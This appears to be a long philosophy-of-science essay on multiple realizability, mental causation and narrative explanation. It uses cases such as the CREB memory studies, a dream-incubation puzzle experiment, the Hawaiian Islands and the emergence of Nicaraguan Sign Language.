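The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn that shows what we could miss by looking only at physiology. An American pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. We can predict that he will dial another 1, because he wants help and knows that the emergency number is 911. People could learn the number and notice an accident in countless ways that have nothing in common physiologically, so a physiologist could explain each call separately and never notice that all the callers wanted help and knew the number. Similarly, a deaf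 child may sign "more" when her cup is empty, and the same generalisation about wants and words covers her and the girl who speaks, though one uses her hands and the other her mouth.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim defended reduction against this argument by arguing that we can reduce a kind piece by piece. Temperature, for example, is multiply realised. In a gas, it is the average energy of the molecules' motion, but a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can also have a temperature. Physicists still count temperature as a successful reduction, with a separate bridge law for each case. We could likewise have one reduction of pain for humans and another for octopuses.

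Kim argued further that a kind realised in very different ways isn't a proper scientific kind. He used the example of jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If we had tested only jadeite, we would have no reason to expect our results to hold for nephrite. Kim concluded that if the physical states that realise pain are as different as these minerals, "pain" also names several kinds, and there is no single science of it.

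Mineralogists have to treat jadeite and nephrite separately, but both are very tough stones that take a fine polish, so some of what a carver learns from one holds for the other. Whether jade is a useful kind depends on what we want to explain. Wants seem to be a useful kind in the way jade is for the carver, because children whose brains differ in detail all tend to ask for what they want. Parents fill the cup when a child says or signs "more", whichever neurons she uses, so learning gives different brains the same habits. Kim could reply that this explanation is itself physical. Even if it is, it explains why the psychological generalisation holds, and so gives us a reason to keep using it.

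Multiple realisation is less useful as an argument against reduction when the thing to be explained is a single event. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, separates the claim that physics can explain every event that higher-level sciences explain from the claim that it can explain all their laws. Fodor's argument is about laws. Only one physical process realised the student's dream on Monday night, and a neuroscientist who traced that process would not need a bridge law covering every possible dream of a train. So if a physical account of Monday's dream leaves something out, multiple realisation is not the reason.

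### Molecules and levels

John Bickle, another defender of reduction, thinks that neuroscientists already reduce the mind to molecules, without bridge laws, whenever they change a molecule and find that behaviour changes. His main example in *Philosophy and Neuroscience* (2003) is memory. In 1994 Alcino Silva and his colleagues reported on mice that lacked the main forms of CREB, a protein that helps switch on genes when connections between neurons grow stronger. The mice learned to fear a box where they had been shocked, and they still froze when put back in it half an hour later, but after a day they had largely forgotten. Fruit flies and sea slugs also need versions of this protein for lasting memories, which Bickle counts as evidence against multiple realisation. He thinks that once we have a molecular explanation, psychological theories remain useful for suggesting experiments but no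 longer explain anything.

Carl Craver, whose test for the parts of a mechanism is one of mechanists' main tools, describes the same research differently. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007) he describes four levels: a mouse finding its way through a maze, its hippocampus forming a map, connections between neurons strengthening, and molecules letting charged particles into a cell. Findings at each level limit what can be true at the others. For example, a chemical change that wears off in an hour can't by itself store a memory that lasts for months. Neuroscientists make progress by adding such constraints from higher and lower levels, and no single level contains the real explanation.

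The CREB experiment fits Craver's picture better than Bickle's. Silva and his colleagues could tell that the protein mattered for lasting memory, and not just for seeing or moving, because they tested the mice's behaviour at different times after the shock. Bickle could say that we can ignore the behaviour once it has led us to the molecule, but the claim that CREB explains lasting memory is still a claim about memory. The same protein presumably helps the toddler remember "more", "milk" and "no" from one meal to the next, so it cannot explain why she says one word and not another.

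### Taking a computer apart

In *Vision* (1982) the British neuroscientist David Marr argued that we need to ask three kinds of question about anything that processes information. He illustrated them with a cash register:

- At the computational level, we ask what it does and why. It adds up prices, and addition is the right operation partly because the total should not depend on the order in which a customer puts things on the counter.
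- At the algorithmic level, we ask how it represents numbers and what steps it takes. It might use decimal digits, add them from right to left and carry the tens.
- At the implementational level, we ask what carries out these steps, such as gears or transistors.

Marr thought that researchers who study only neurons are like people who try to understand how birds fly by studying only feathers. This claim is hard to check on a brain because nobody knows the right answers about how a brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a 1970s computer chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 of the chip's transistors as it started up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the games as if they were three behaviours of an animal.

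They first removed one transistor at a time, much as neurologists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two of the games. These transistors carry out small steps, such as part of an addition, that only some of the games needed, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

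Other methods were no better. Some transistors switched on more often when the last dot on the screen had a certain brightness, but the five the researchers singled out had no direct role in setting that brightness. Regions of the chip produced rhythms that looked like brain waves but were only by-products of its work. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. None of these results would have led anyone to the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the chip reads an instruction, fetches two numbers, adds them and stores the result.

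Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor, and that they could not make the chip perform one simple operation at a time, which would have made the removals more informative. Neuroscientists also do not usually apply each method this mechanically. So the study shows that these methods can fail even with complete data, but it does not show that neuroscientists cannot understand brains.

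The study also does not refute explanatory reduction, because engineers do explain what the chip does in terms of its transistors. They can do so because they know what the transistors are supposed to do together. But as with the circuit that could compute either "and" or "or", we would have to look beyond the transistors that add numbers to find out whether the numbers stand for a player's score or a character's position on the screen.

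In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), John Krakauer and his colleagues similarly argued that neuroscientists should analyse what an animal or person is doing before they look for the circuits responsible. People with Parkinson's disease, for example, move slowly, but in a 2007 experiment by Pietro Mazzoni, Krakauer and a colleague, patients could move as quickly and accurately as healthy people. They needed more attempts to produce the same number of fast movements, as if speed seemed less worth the effort. Knowing this, researchers can look for circuits that weigh up effort, which they would not have thought to do if they knew only that the disease kills dopamine cells and makes people slow.

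A reductionist can accept all this as advice about the order of research. We may need to know that the girl is asking for milk before we can find the circuits involved, but not need to mention it once we have found them. Kim's argument goes further and concludes that her desire for milk has no effects unless it is something physical.

### Does content have any work to do?

Davidson had argued that a want can cause an action because physical laws may cover both events. Kim thought that this left the want with nothing to do as a want. His exclusion argument, applied to the toddler, runs as follows:

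1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. So events in the girl's brain and nerves were enough to make her mouth move as it did.
2. Effects do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes. Two gunmen may occasionally hit the same man in the heart at the same moment, but it would be a strange coincidence if something like this happened whenever anybody spoke.
3. So either her wanting milk was identical with something physical, or it did not cause her mouth to move.

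Kim thought this was a reason to accept that wants are physical, not to stop talking about them. To identify the girl's want for milk, we first define it by its role, as a state that an empty cup tends to bring about, that makes her ask for milk or reach for the jug, and that ends when she drinks. Then we find the brain state that plays this role in her. That state is her want, so her want causes whatever the state causes. Kim thought this method would work for wants and beliefs, but he doubted that it would work for the way pain feels.

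Putnam's externalism makes this harder. Oscar and his double on Twin Earth mean different things by "water", but their mouths make the same movements when they say it, because their brains send the same signals. The difference between H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth seems to have no effect on what either does at that moment. Perhaps only the part of content that the doubles share causes speech, or perhaps their surroundings explain something else, such as how the brain came to respond to water with that word.

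Other critics think Kim's premises imply that too many things have no effects. *A Neuroscience Levels of Explanation Approach to the Mind and the Brain* includes John Searle's well-known example of a piston, which is solid because of how its molecules are arranged. We don't conclude from this that its solidity has no effects. Kim could agree about the piston, because its solidity is nothing over and above the arrangement of its molecules. He would only ask Searle to accept that wants are likewise nothing over and above what happens in the brain.

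Interventionists, who define causes by what would happen if we changed them, ask which description of a cause picks out what made the difference. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon called Sophie that had learned to peck at anything red and was shown a scarlet tile. The tile's scarlet color was enough to make her peck, but she would also have pecked a crimson tile, so its redness made the difference. Similarly, if a few of the toddler's neurons had fired differently but she had still wanted milk, she would probably still have said "more". If she hadn't wanted milk, she would have kept quiet. So her wanting milk seems a better explanation of why she spoke than a list of exactly which neurons fired.

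A reductionist can reply that a broader brain state, covering every pattern of firing that would have made her say "more", made just as much difference. But this reductionism is weaker than it may seem, because unless the patterns have something else in common, we can tell which ones belong together only by asking which of them amount to wanting milk.

An intervention also has to leave other influences on the outcome alone, but nobody can change the content of a dream without changing the brain, which influences what the dreamer does next. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner concluded that, on Woodward's original definition, no one can intervene on a mental state to test its physical effects. Woodward replied that we need to hold fixed only separate causes, not what a factor is made of. We can't change the picture on a television without changing the dots on the screen, but we can still say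 that the picture of a spider made someone scream.

The choice between them affects how scientists can interpret their results. According to Dijkstra and de Bruin (2016), in *Cognitive Neuroscience and Causal Inference*, Woodward's view lets researchers draw causal conclusions both when they change someone's mental state and measure the brain, and when they stimulate the brain and ask about the mental state. Baumgartner's view allows only the second. Woodward's view is closer to how people normally find out about causes. If we rejected it, we couldn't say that a child fell asleep because a story had calmed her. But accepting it means no longer trying to separate a mental state from its physical basis, so we can't use it to refute the claim that only the physical basis has effects.

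Rolls (2021), in *Mind Causality*, tries to avoid the competition between mental and neural causes. He holds that mental and neural descriptions are about the same process at different levels, and that causes operate only within a level. Neurons affect neurons, and the girl's want may lead to a decision to speak, but her want doesn't cause any neuron to fire. This removes one of the two rival causes, but it also means that her want did not move her lips, contrary to what most of us believe.

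### Puzzles planted in dreams

Whatever we decide about content and the brain, we can ask whether what people dream about affects what they do the next day. Konkoly, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep*, tried to find out by prompting dreams about particular topics. They recruited 20 people, most of whom often had lucid dreams, in which the sleeper knows she is dreaming. In the evening, participants worked on each puzzle for three minutes while listening to a soundtrack unique to that puzzle, and continued until they had failed to solve four.

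The researchers woke the participants at four in the morning and then let them go back to sleep. During REM sleep, they played the soundtracks or titles of about half the unsolved puzzles, chosen at random. They had asked participants to work on a puzzle in their dreams if they heard its sound. The researchers then woke the participants from REM sleep and asked them what they had dreamed. Two raters who did not know which sounds had played decided which puzzles, if any, each report was about. In the morning, the participants tried the puzzles again. The analysis covered 35 nights.

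Playing a puzzle's sounds made it significantly more likely to come up in dreams, and 15 of the 20 participants had at least one dream connected with an unsolved puzzle. The effect on solving was much less clear. Participants solved 30% of the puzzles whose sounds had played and 22% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. They solved 42% of the puzzles they had dreamed about and 17% of the rest. That difference was barely statistically significant, and it narrowly missed significance in a second analysis that took the sounds into account.

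The results don't establish that dreaming about a puzzle helped people solve it, because the researchers chose at random which sounds to play, not which puzzles people dreamed about. A participant may have dreamed about a puzzle because it interested her or because she had nearly solved it, and either could also explain why she solved it in the morning. She may also have thought more about the puzzle after describing her dream.

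People were no more likely to solve a puzzle when they reported hearing its soundtrack in a dream. This is some evidence that the content of the dreams mattered and not just the sounds. But there were only 21 such cases, and Konkoly and colleagues suggest that the sounds may have partly woken these sleepers.

The 12 participants who had dreamed more about the puzzles whose sounds had played than about the others solved 40% of those puzzles and 20% of the rest. The other eight participants did not benefit from the sounds. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose it after seeing the results and grouped people by how they had responded to the sounds. Someone whose sleeping brain responds strongly to sounds may both dream more about the puzzles and do more unconscious work on them.

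Unconscious work on problems during sleep is a serious possibility. Konkoly and colleagues describe an earlier study that played sounds to people in deep non-REM sleep. The sleepers later solved 32% of the puzzles associated with those sounds, compared with 21% of the others. Mackenzie notes in *Scientists infiltrated volunteers' dreams to boost their creative thinking* that unconscious activity may do the creative work and dreams may only reflect the results. In *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations*, REM sleep weakened people's strong but unhelpful associations with a riddle but did not by itself make them more likely to solve it.

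Prompting people to dream about a topic seems to help with looser kinds of creativity. In *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset increases post-sleep creative performance*, Haar Horowitz, Esfahany and colleagues (2023) used spoken prompts to get people to dream about trees as they fell asleep. Afterwards, these people did better on creative tasks about trees than people who had napped without the prompts or had thought about trees while awake. Here, too, the prompts may have helped partly in some way other than through the dreams.

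Researchers could do better by prompting dreams about the same topic in several ways, using sounds for some sleepers, smells for others, and only a suggestion at bedtime for the rest. If the methods helped people solve a puzzle in proportion to how often they made them dream about it, the dreams would probably be responsible, since the methods have little else in common. This would separate the effect of the dream from that of the prompt, but no experiment could separate the effect of the dream's content from that of the brain activity that realised it.

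The experiment also shows why it is hard to leave content out of an explanation. The researchers paired soundtracks with puzzles at random for each participant, so the same music could bring one puzzle into one person's dream and a different puzzle into another's. The sound waves were the same, so to explain the difference we have to mention what each person had learned to associate with the music the evening before.

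### Meaning and history as causes

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell thinks that neuroscience should recognise such facts as causes. In *Beyond Mechanism*, Potter and Mitchell (2025) object to what they call the driving view, in which one set of neurons sets off the next until the animal moves. This view has become more tempting since researchers learned to switch neurons on with light, because activating a few cells can make a mouse avoid something or start eating.

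Potter and Mitchell argue that such experiments find only what triggers a behaviour. They borrow a distinction from Fred Dretske, who also tried to explain content by the function of indicating things. Turning the key is the triggering cause of a car's starting. The structuring causes are the events that led to the car's wiring, and they explain why turning the key starts the engine rather than sounding the horn. In a brain, the structuring causes include evolution and everything the animal has learned. They set what the neuroscientist Peter Tse calls a neuron's criteria, the patterns of input it will respond to.

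Potter and Mitchell also propose that there is semantic causation, in which a pattern of brain activity has its effects because of what it means to the animal. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* gives the example of an animal that learns that a tone signals a reward and approaches when it hears it. Experimenters then make the tone signal a punishment, and the animal learns to keep away. The tone still produces much the same activity in the part of the brain that handles sound, but other areas now respond to it differently. On this view, the meaning of the tone has changed.

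A reductionist would say that "meaning" and "history" are shorthand here for physical causes. When the animal learned the new rule, the connections between its neurons changed, so the signal now takes a different route. If we knew the present state of every connection, knowing how it came about would not help us predict what the animal will do next. The lightning copy of Davidson, which has no history, would behave just as he did.

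Potter and Mitchell give two replies to the claim that the real causes are all at the lowest level. One is that neurons are noisy, so the physical state at one moment does not determine the next, which leaves room for the organisation of the whole system to influence what happens. But chance doesn't seem to allow for that influence, because Kim could change his first premise to say that physical causes fix the probability of every physical event, and his argument would work as before.

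Their other reply is stronger. Neurons often respond to the general pattern of their input, such as the rate of incoming signals, so changes in the details often make no difference unless they change the pattern. This is the argument about Sophie and the scarlet tile, and it shows that the best explanation of a behaviour need not be the most detailed one. It does not show that the pattern is non-physical, and Potter and Mitchell do not think it is.

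It is hard to say what makes a pattern's meaning responsible for its effects. Mitchell writes in The Transmitter that a pattern's meaning is nothing more than the effects it has on the rest of the system. If so, the meaning can't explain the effects, because the two are the same thing. This view also makes it hard to see how a pattern could ever misrepresent anything. For example, a signal that makes a frog snap at a lead pellet has the same immediate effects as one that makes it snap at a fly.

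Elsewhere, Potter and Mitchell ground meaning in an animal's history of learning, as Dretske did, and this works better. The tone came to mean punishment because punishments followed it, and those past events explain why the animal's brain now responds to the tone by making it retreat. The events are physical, so a reductionist has no reason to reject them. But describing them is not a shorter way of describing the brain's present connections, just as saying "the electrician wired it that way" is not a shorter way of describing the wiring.

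In the same discussion, the philosopher Aliya Rumana doubts that neuroscience needs as much reform as Potter and Mitchell think. She points out that researchers often learn what neurons respond to by varying the task an animal performs, so they already study more than triggers. She also thinks they usually have to find a trigger before they can ask why it has its effects. Both points seem right, and they make the proposal less radical, but they don't refute it.

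A complete record of the student's brain on Monday night would include any remaining traces of a train she once missed and how they became active during her dream, but not the train itself. If content depends on history, we could not tell from the record alone what the traces were of. We would also need a physical account of the day she missed the train, and we would not know which day to look at unless we already suspected that she had dreamed about a train.

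## Narrative explanation: does it add to causal explanation or replace it?

To find out which train the student dreamed about, we would have to trace how a day at a station, perhaps years earlier, came to matter again on Monday night, which means telling a story. Historians, geologists and evolutionary biologists often explain single events this way, and philosophers disagree about whether a story explains anything that a list of causes cannot.

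### Chronicles and stories

On Sunday the student bought new shoes. On Monday she revised until midnight. That night she dreamed of missing a train. These sentences form a chronicle, which lists events about one subject in the order they happened. "She revised until midnight, went to bed afraid of Thursday, and so dreamed of being late" is a narrative, because it connects the events. It is a narrative explanation only if those connections explain the dream.

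Morgan and Wise (2017), in *Narrative science and narrative knowing*, point out that a narrative need not be chronological, since an anthropologist can relate how a community's customs fit together. They also note that scientists may discover what evidence they still lack by constructing a narrative. But some stories are only a way of presenting another kind of explanation. Farrell (2024), in *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are*, gives the example of a car engine. We can tell a story about how petrol enters the tank and ends up moving the car, but the mechanism provides the explanation, and a diagram would work as well.

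### Hempel and the cracked radiator

Carl Hempel applied his covering-law model to history in "The Function of General Laws in History" (1942). Roth's *The Philosophical Structure of Historical Explanation* (2020) finds little sign that the article had much influence in its first dozen years. *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) blames it for "several fruitless decades of debate".

Hempel's example was a car radiator that cracks overnight. The owner left the car in the street with the radiator full of water and the cap screwed tight, and the temperature fell from 39°F to 25°F. From these facts and the laws about how water freezes and how its pressure then rises, we can deduce that the radiator will crack. Hempel thought historians can rarely make such a deduction. They might say that farmers left the Dust Bowl for California because drought and sandstorms had made their lives precarious and California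 seemed to offer something better. This explanation relies on a generalisation such as "people tend to move to places with better living conditions", which nobody can state precisely enough to test. Hempel called such a story an explanation sketch, which further research would have to fill out.

The radiator story loses nothing when we turn it into a deduction, but other stories are harder to convert. *Narratives and Causal Explanation* describes how the British astronomer Arthur Eddington came to photograph stars near the eclipsed sun in 1919. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would bend their light by 1.74 seconds of arc, twice the Newtonian figure. Eddington was a Quaker and a pacifist, the First World War had cut British scientists off from German ones, and in 1916 the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter wrote to him about Einstein's recent work. It is hard to imagine a law that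 connects Eddington's religion, the war and the letter with a measurement of starlight.

Hempel could answer that we need a law only for each step. But a law like "pacifists welcome theories from enemy countries" is no better than the one about farmers. If Woodward is right that a cause is something that would make a difference if we changed it, we can have good evidence that de Sitter's letter mattered without knowing any such law. We would still need evidence, as Hempel demanded, that each step in the story led to the next.

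### Knowing how it turned out

The philosopher Arthur Danto noticed that historians describe events in ways nobody could have at the time. Roth (2017), in *Essentially narrative explanations*, gives the example that the 40th President of the United States starred in *Bedtime for Bonzo*. Ronald Reagan made the film in 1951, but nobody could describe him this way until thirty years later. Danto called such statements narrative sentences. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who writes down everything that happens, including what people think, as it happens. The Chronicler could not write in 1618 that the Thirty Years War had begun.

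The recording of the student's brain has the same limitation. If she fails on Thursday, Monday's dream becomes the dream she had three days before she failed, and nothing recorded on Monday shows this.

Yet a sentence whose truth depends on a later event may explain nothing. In *Narrative Explanation*, Velleman (2003) discusses an example from the philosopher Noël Carroll. The Greek astronomer Aristarchus anticipated Copernicus, but saying so explains neither man's theory if Copernicus did not get the idea from him.

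Roth makes the stronger claim that only a narrative can explain a narrative sentence, because the outcome it describes is not an instance of any standard kind. Historians have no equivalent of the periodic table that settles what makes up a revolution. For the same reason, he thinks different histories do not add up to a single universal one. He also holds that in history, describing a sequence of events already justifies the causal links in it. *Narratives and Causal Explanation* objects that this leaves us unable to tell a causal sequence from any other. Roth's claim also seems to concern our descriptions more than the events. People in 1618 could have explained why fighting had broken out in Bohemia without knowing that it would last thirty years.

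### Seeing the whole

Other philosophers think a story explains events by how it arranges them. Louis Mink said that a historian lets us grasp together events that people lived through one at a time. Velleman illustrates this with *Treasure Island*, where we understand each episode by how it helps or hinders the search for the treasure. David Hull thought that a story also needs a central subject that lasts through the changes and connects the events.

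Farrell replies that coherence is only a minimum requirement. Any scientific hypothesis has to be consistent before anyone will consider it, but nobody takes consistency as a reason to believe it. Her reply also counts against the philosophers who treated dreams as texts.

Ereshefsky and Turner, in *Historicity and explanation*, keep Hull's central subject but add that the events must be causes and move towards the outcome. Their example is the Hawaiian Islands, which lie in a line with the largest at the eastern end. As the Pacific plate has moved north-west over a hot spot in the earth's mantle, the volcanoes there have made one island after another. Kauai is about five million years old, Oahu about three million, and the island of Hawaii only about 400,000, so erosion has had less time to wear it down.

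They contrast this with a story in which Ada runs for a train, her shopping bag reminds another passenger, Benson, that he needs groceries, and Cecilia sees Benson choosing apples and buys some too. They think something is missing from this story, even though each event causes the next, because no single subject develops. But perhaps the story is only dull, since it does name causes of Cecilia's purchase: if Ada had missed the train, Cecilia might not have bought apples. A central subject may make a story easier to follow without making it more explanatory.

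Velleman thinks a sequence of events becomes a story through its effect on our feelings. Aristotle mentions a man who murdered Mitys and later died when a statue of Mitys fell on him. Even if we take the death for an accident, it makes a good story because it satisfies our indignation. Velleman compares this to hearing a clock go "tick-tock", with the second sound as an ending, although that distinction is not in the clock. Fear tends to start a pattern of feeling, because it makes us do something about the danger, while grief and relief can complete one. He warns that an audience whose feelings have come to rest may believe it has learned how the events came about, and he worries about how this affects juries.

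Velleman's account explains well why people tell stories and believe too many of them. It doesn't fit the geologists' explanation of the Hawaiian Islands, which people can understand without feeling anything about it. He could reply that this explanation is causal and isn't a story in his sense.

In *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, Siegel looks for an account of understanding that requires more than knowing causes but is more than a feeling, using an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis writes someone a letter of recommendation. The candidate gets the job, meets a partner there and has children, who have children of their own. "Lewis's letter caused these grandchildren to exist" is true but baffling. Learning about the partner and the children helps a great deal, while learning that the letter went by post and that an admirer of Lewis sat on the hiring committee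 doesn't, although these are causes too. Siegel concludes that we understand an outcome when we grasp how each event bears on it, and that we only seem to understand if the causes are not real.

Part of the difference here is causal, because the post and the committee explain only how the letter led to the job. But Siegel also tries another version, in which the candidate met Y in 1991 and A and B were born. These are the same events, but a reader who doesn't know who Y, A and B are can't make sense of them, so in this version we lose only the understanding.

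### Forks in the road

John Beatty thinks that narratives are for explaining outcomes that might not have happened. A narrative traces the course events took through points where they could have gone differently. Eric Desjardins adds probabilities to this account. If an outcome requires events to go a particular way at two such points, and the chance of that is 0.5 at each, its probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If an earlier change reduces the first chance to 0.2, the probability falls to 0.1.

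Ereshefsky and Turner object that this makes almost everything a narrative. A piece of copper dissolves because someone dropped it in sulphuric acid, which they might not have done, but Hempel's model handles that case well. Beatty also says that narratives would be superfluous in a deterministic world whose laws and starting conditions we knew. Ereshefsky and Turner reply that people who don't know everything would want narratives whether or not the world is deterministic.

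Some historical outcomes are also hard to avoid. Kim Sterelny argues that the First World War would probably have happened even if nobody had shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, because many other conditions favoured it. He contrasts this with a battle lost because the admiral has a stroke at the critical moment. To explain the defeat, we have to follow the actual sequence of events.

Adrian Currie distinguishes outcomes by how complicated they are. Some events in the earth's past are instances of a general model. For example, ice reflects sunlight, so a growing ice sheet cools the planet and produces more ice, which may be how the whole earth once froze. The huge size of the sauropod dinosaurs, however, needed many separate conditions, including air-filled bones and swallowing food without chewing it, and no single model covers them all. Currie later called such outcomes "peculiar", meaning that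 how they can change depends on the processes that produced them. Farrell objects that this is true of every outcome, so Currie has not shown how one could be more peculiar than another.

Daniel Swaim argues that the evidence usually leaves open several histories, which he calls a possibility space, and that a known causal mechanism gives us a reason to prefer one of them. Farrell points out that scientists in every field have to choose between hypotheses that fit the evidence. She is right that this doesn't set narratives apart, but Swaim's requirement of a known mechanism is useful for dreams. The student could have dreamed of a train because of the exam or because of an advertisement she saw on the bus, and both make coherent stories. Evidence about how sleeping brains revive alarming memories would count in favour of the exam.

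### Farrell's account

Farrell treats narrative explanation as a kind of causal explanation. She argues that we need one when we want to explain a single event whose link to its first relevant cause is unstable. Woodward calls a causal link unstable if it holds only under a narrow range of background conditions. The first relevant cause is where the story has to begin, which depends on what we want to know.

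Her example is an account by the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy of how humans came to have language, unusual willingness to co-operate and a sophisticated grasp of other minds. Hrdy asks why we developed these abilities and other apes did not, so her story begins with the last ancestor we share with chimpanzees and bonobos. Call its mental abilities b and ours e. Our abilities certainly depend on those of our ancestors, but the link is very unstable, because the same ancestor also gave rise to chimpanzees. Knowing b therefore makes e hardly any more probable:

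> Pr(e | b) ≈ Pr(e)

Hrdy fills the gap with events. Some change in the environment led our ancestors to help raise one another's young. Children could then take longer to grow up, their brains could become larger, and natural selection could shape new abilities in those brains. If h is the start of shared child-rearing, then

> Pr(e | b, h) > Pr(e | b)

and each further event should raise the probability again. Farrell thinks this explains why philosophers have praised detailed narratives without being able to say what the detail is for.

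She judges a narrative explanation in three ways:

- How much do the events in it raise the probability of the outcome?
- What evidence is there that these events happened?
- What evidence is there that events of the first kind cause events of the next?

The last two need separate evidence. Hrdy cites studies of living monkeys as evidence that shared child-rearing makes animals more tolerant about sharing food, but these studies do not show that our ancestors ever raised their young together.

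The first test has some awkward results. In an example due to Deborah Rosen, a golfer slices her shot, and the ball hits a branch and bounces into the hole. The slice made this outcome less likely, yet we can't explain how the ball got there without mentioning the slice. Farrell allows that extra events do not always raise the probability. An event can also make an outcome much more likely while explaining very little. If the student was already dreaming of a platform, a train was quite likely to follow, but anyone puzzled about why she dreamed of missing a train would be just as puzzled about the platform. So we also have to ask how far back towards the first relevant cause a story reaches.

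### Mechanisms that run once

Stuart Glennan would rather call such a sequence an ephemeral mechanism. His example is the death of the French critic Roland Barthes, who was knocked down by a laundry van in 1980 while walking home from a lunch with the politician François Mitterrand and died about a month later. No regular process brought Barthes and the van together, but once they met, each interaction was of a dependable kind, since vans do injure the pedestrians they hit.

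Farrell objects that some of the links in a story like Hrdy's are not dependable, that its pieces are events, not parts, and that a mechanism explains because it works regularly. The last objection fails if we accept the minimal definition of a mechanism, which does not require regularity, but the other two are harder to answer. Currie adds that the causes in a complex history differ too much in scale to be components of one thing. In Eddington's case, the war lasted four years and the eclipse a few minutes. The war was also more like a condition that limited every step than a step in the sequence.

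Glennan's account therefore fits the seconds before the train appeared in the student's dream better than the preceding years. In those seconds, parts of one brain acted on each other, whereas a missed interview, a college timetable and a week of worry are not parts of anything in the same sense.

### Invented reasons

Stories usually explain what people did by what they wanted and believed. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg argues in *How History Gets Things Wrong* (2018) that all such stories are false. He thinks our habit of attributing beliefs and desires to people evolved because it helped our ancestors predict what people nearby would do, but that it fails over longer periods. In his view, neuroscientists have found nothing in rats' place cells that is about a place, so we have no reason to think human brains contain beliefs about anything.

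This argument applies only to narratives that depend on motives, so it would not affect a narrative about the Hawaiian Islands. It also assumes that content would have to be visible in the cells themselves. Shea and Millikan look for content in how the cells' activity has been related to the world, and Rosenberg needs to show that their approach cannot work. Experiments in which people invent reasons for their actions give more practical grounds for distrusting narratives based on motives.

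In the late 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of his brain to treat his epilepsy. The researchers flashed a chicken's claw where only his left hemisphere could see it and a snowy scene where only his right hemisphere could, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. Asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left hemisphere usually controls speech, and his had not seen the snowy scene.

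People with ordinary brains do something similar to what P.S. did. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 volunteers 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Volunteers noticed only 13% of the swaps at once, and no more than 26% even on a generous count. On most of the other swapped trials, they explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The explanations for swapped faces were about as confident and detailed as those for real choices.

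The experiment shows that people can sincerely give a detailed reason for a choice without access to the real one. It doesn't show that they are equally wrong about why they married or changed jobs, because the volunteers were choosing between strangers' faces with nothing at stake. The stories people tell about their choices may also affect what they choose later. In a later study by the same group, volunteers who saw a pair again were more likely to choose the face they had wrongly believed they preferred.

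These results do not support Rosenberg's larger claim. Gazzaniga and LeDoux knew that P.S. had invented his reason because they had a better one: his right hemisphere had seen snow, and a shovel is useful for clearing it. Their explanation is also a short narrative, and it depends on what the pictures showed. The difference is that the researchers had chosen the pictures and could have shown him a beach instead.

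### A language that children made

The birth of Nicaraguan Sign Language is a good case for asking what we would lose if we explained it without a story. We might lose one of the causes, the choice of which causes to mention, or only the feeling that we understand.

Before the 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another and used home-made gestures with their families. In 1977 a school for special education in Managua took in about 50 deaf pupils, and by 1981 more than 200 were enrolled there and at a new vocational school. Teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish, with little success. On the buses and in the playground, the children pooled their gestures into a shared way of signing. Younger children who arrived in the 1980s learned this signing from them and changed it.

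Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Asli Özyürek measured one of these changes in 2004. They compared ten signers who joined the community before 1984, ten who joined in the following decade, and ten who joined after that. Each described a cartoon in which a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball rolls down a steep street. Nicaraguans who could hear made a single gesture for rolling and descending together as they talked about the scene. The oldest group of signers mostly did the same. The two younger groups usually made one sign for rolling and another for the downward path. Signers who separate the two can combine them in new ways, as English speakers do with "roll" and "down".

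A complete account of how a child's brain finds patterns in language would still leave out a cause if it omitted the order of these events. The second group learned differently from the first because it could learn from a shared set of signs that older children had already made, while the first group had no such signs to learn from. Here, the narrative supplies part of the causal explanation.

A general account might still replace the story if we ask a broader question. In Al-Sayyid, a Bedouin village in Israel where deafness runs in families, a sign language arose from the 1930s without a school. In 2005 Wendy Sandler and colleagues reported that its second generation of signers regularly put the verb last, unlike speakers of the surrounding languages. So when enough deaf people live near one another and children learn from them, a language with its own grammar seems likely to follow. We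 can explain why such languages arise without mentioning Managua, as Sterelny leaves out the archduke, but we still need the school to explain why one arose in Nicaragua around 1980.

Telling the story also means choosing among causes. A chronicle would include the revolution of 1979, the growth in enrolment, and the arrival in 1986 of the American linguist Judy Kegl, who came to study the signing. Kegl's visit does not explain how the language began, because pupils were already using it. The revolution is part of the explanation only if its education policy brought more deaf pupils together. Senghas and her colleagues emphasise the young children, while Laura Polich's history of the deaf community gives more weight to the teenagers and young adults who kept meeting after they left school. The two accounts could agree about every event. To decide between them, we would have to know whether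 the language would have developed more differently without the young children or without those later meetings.

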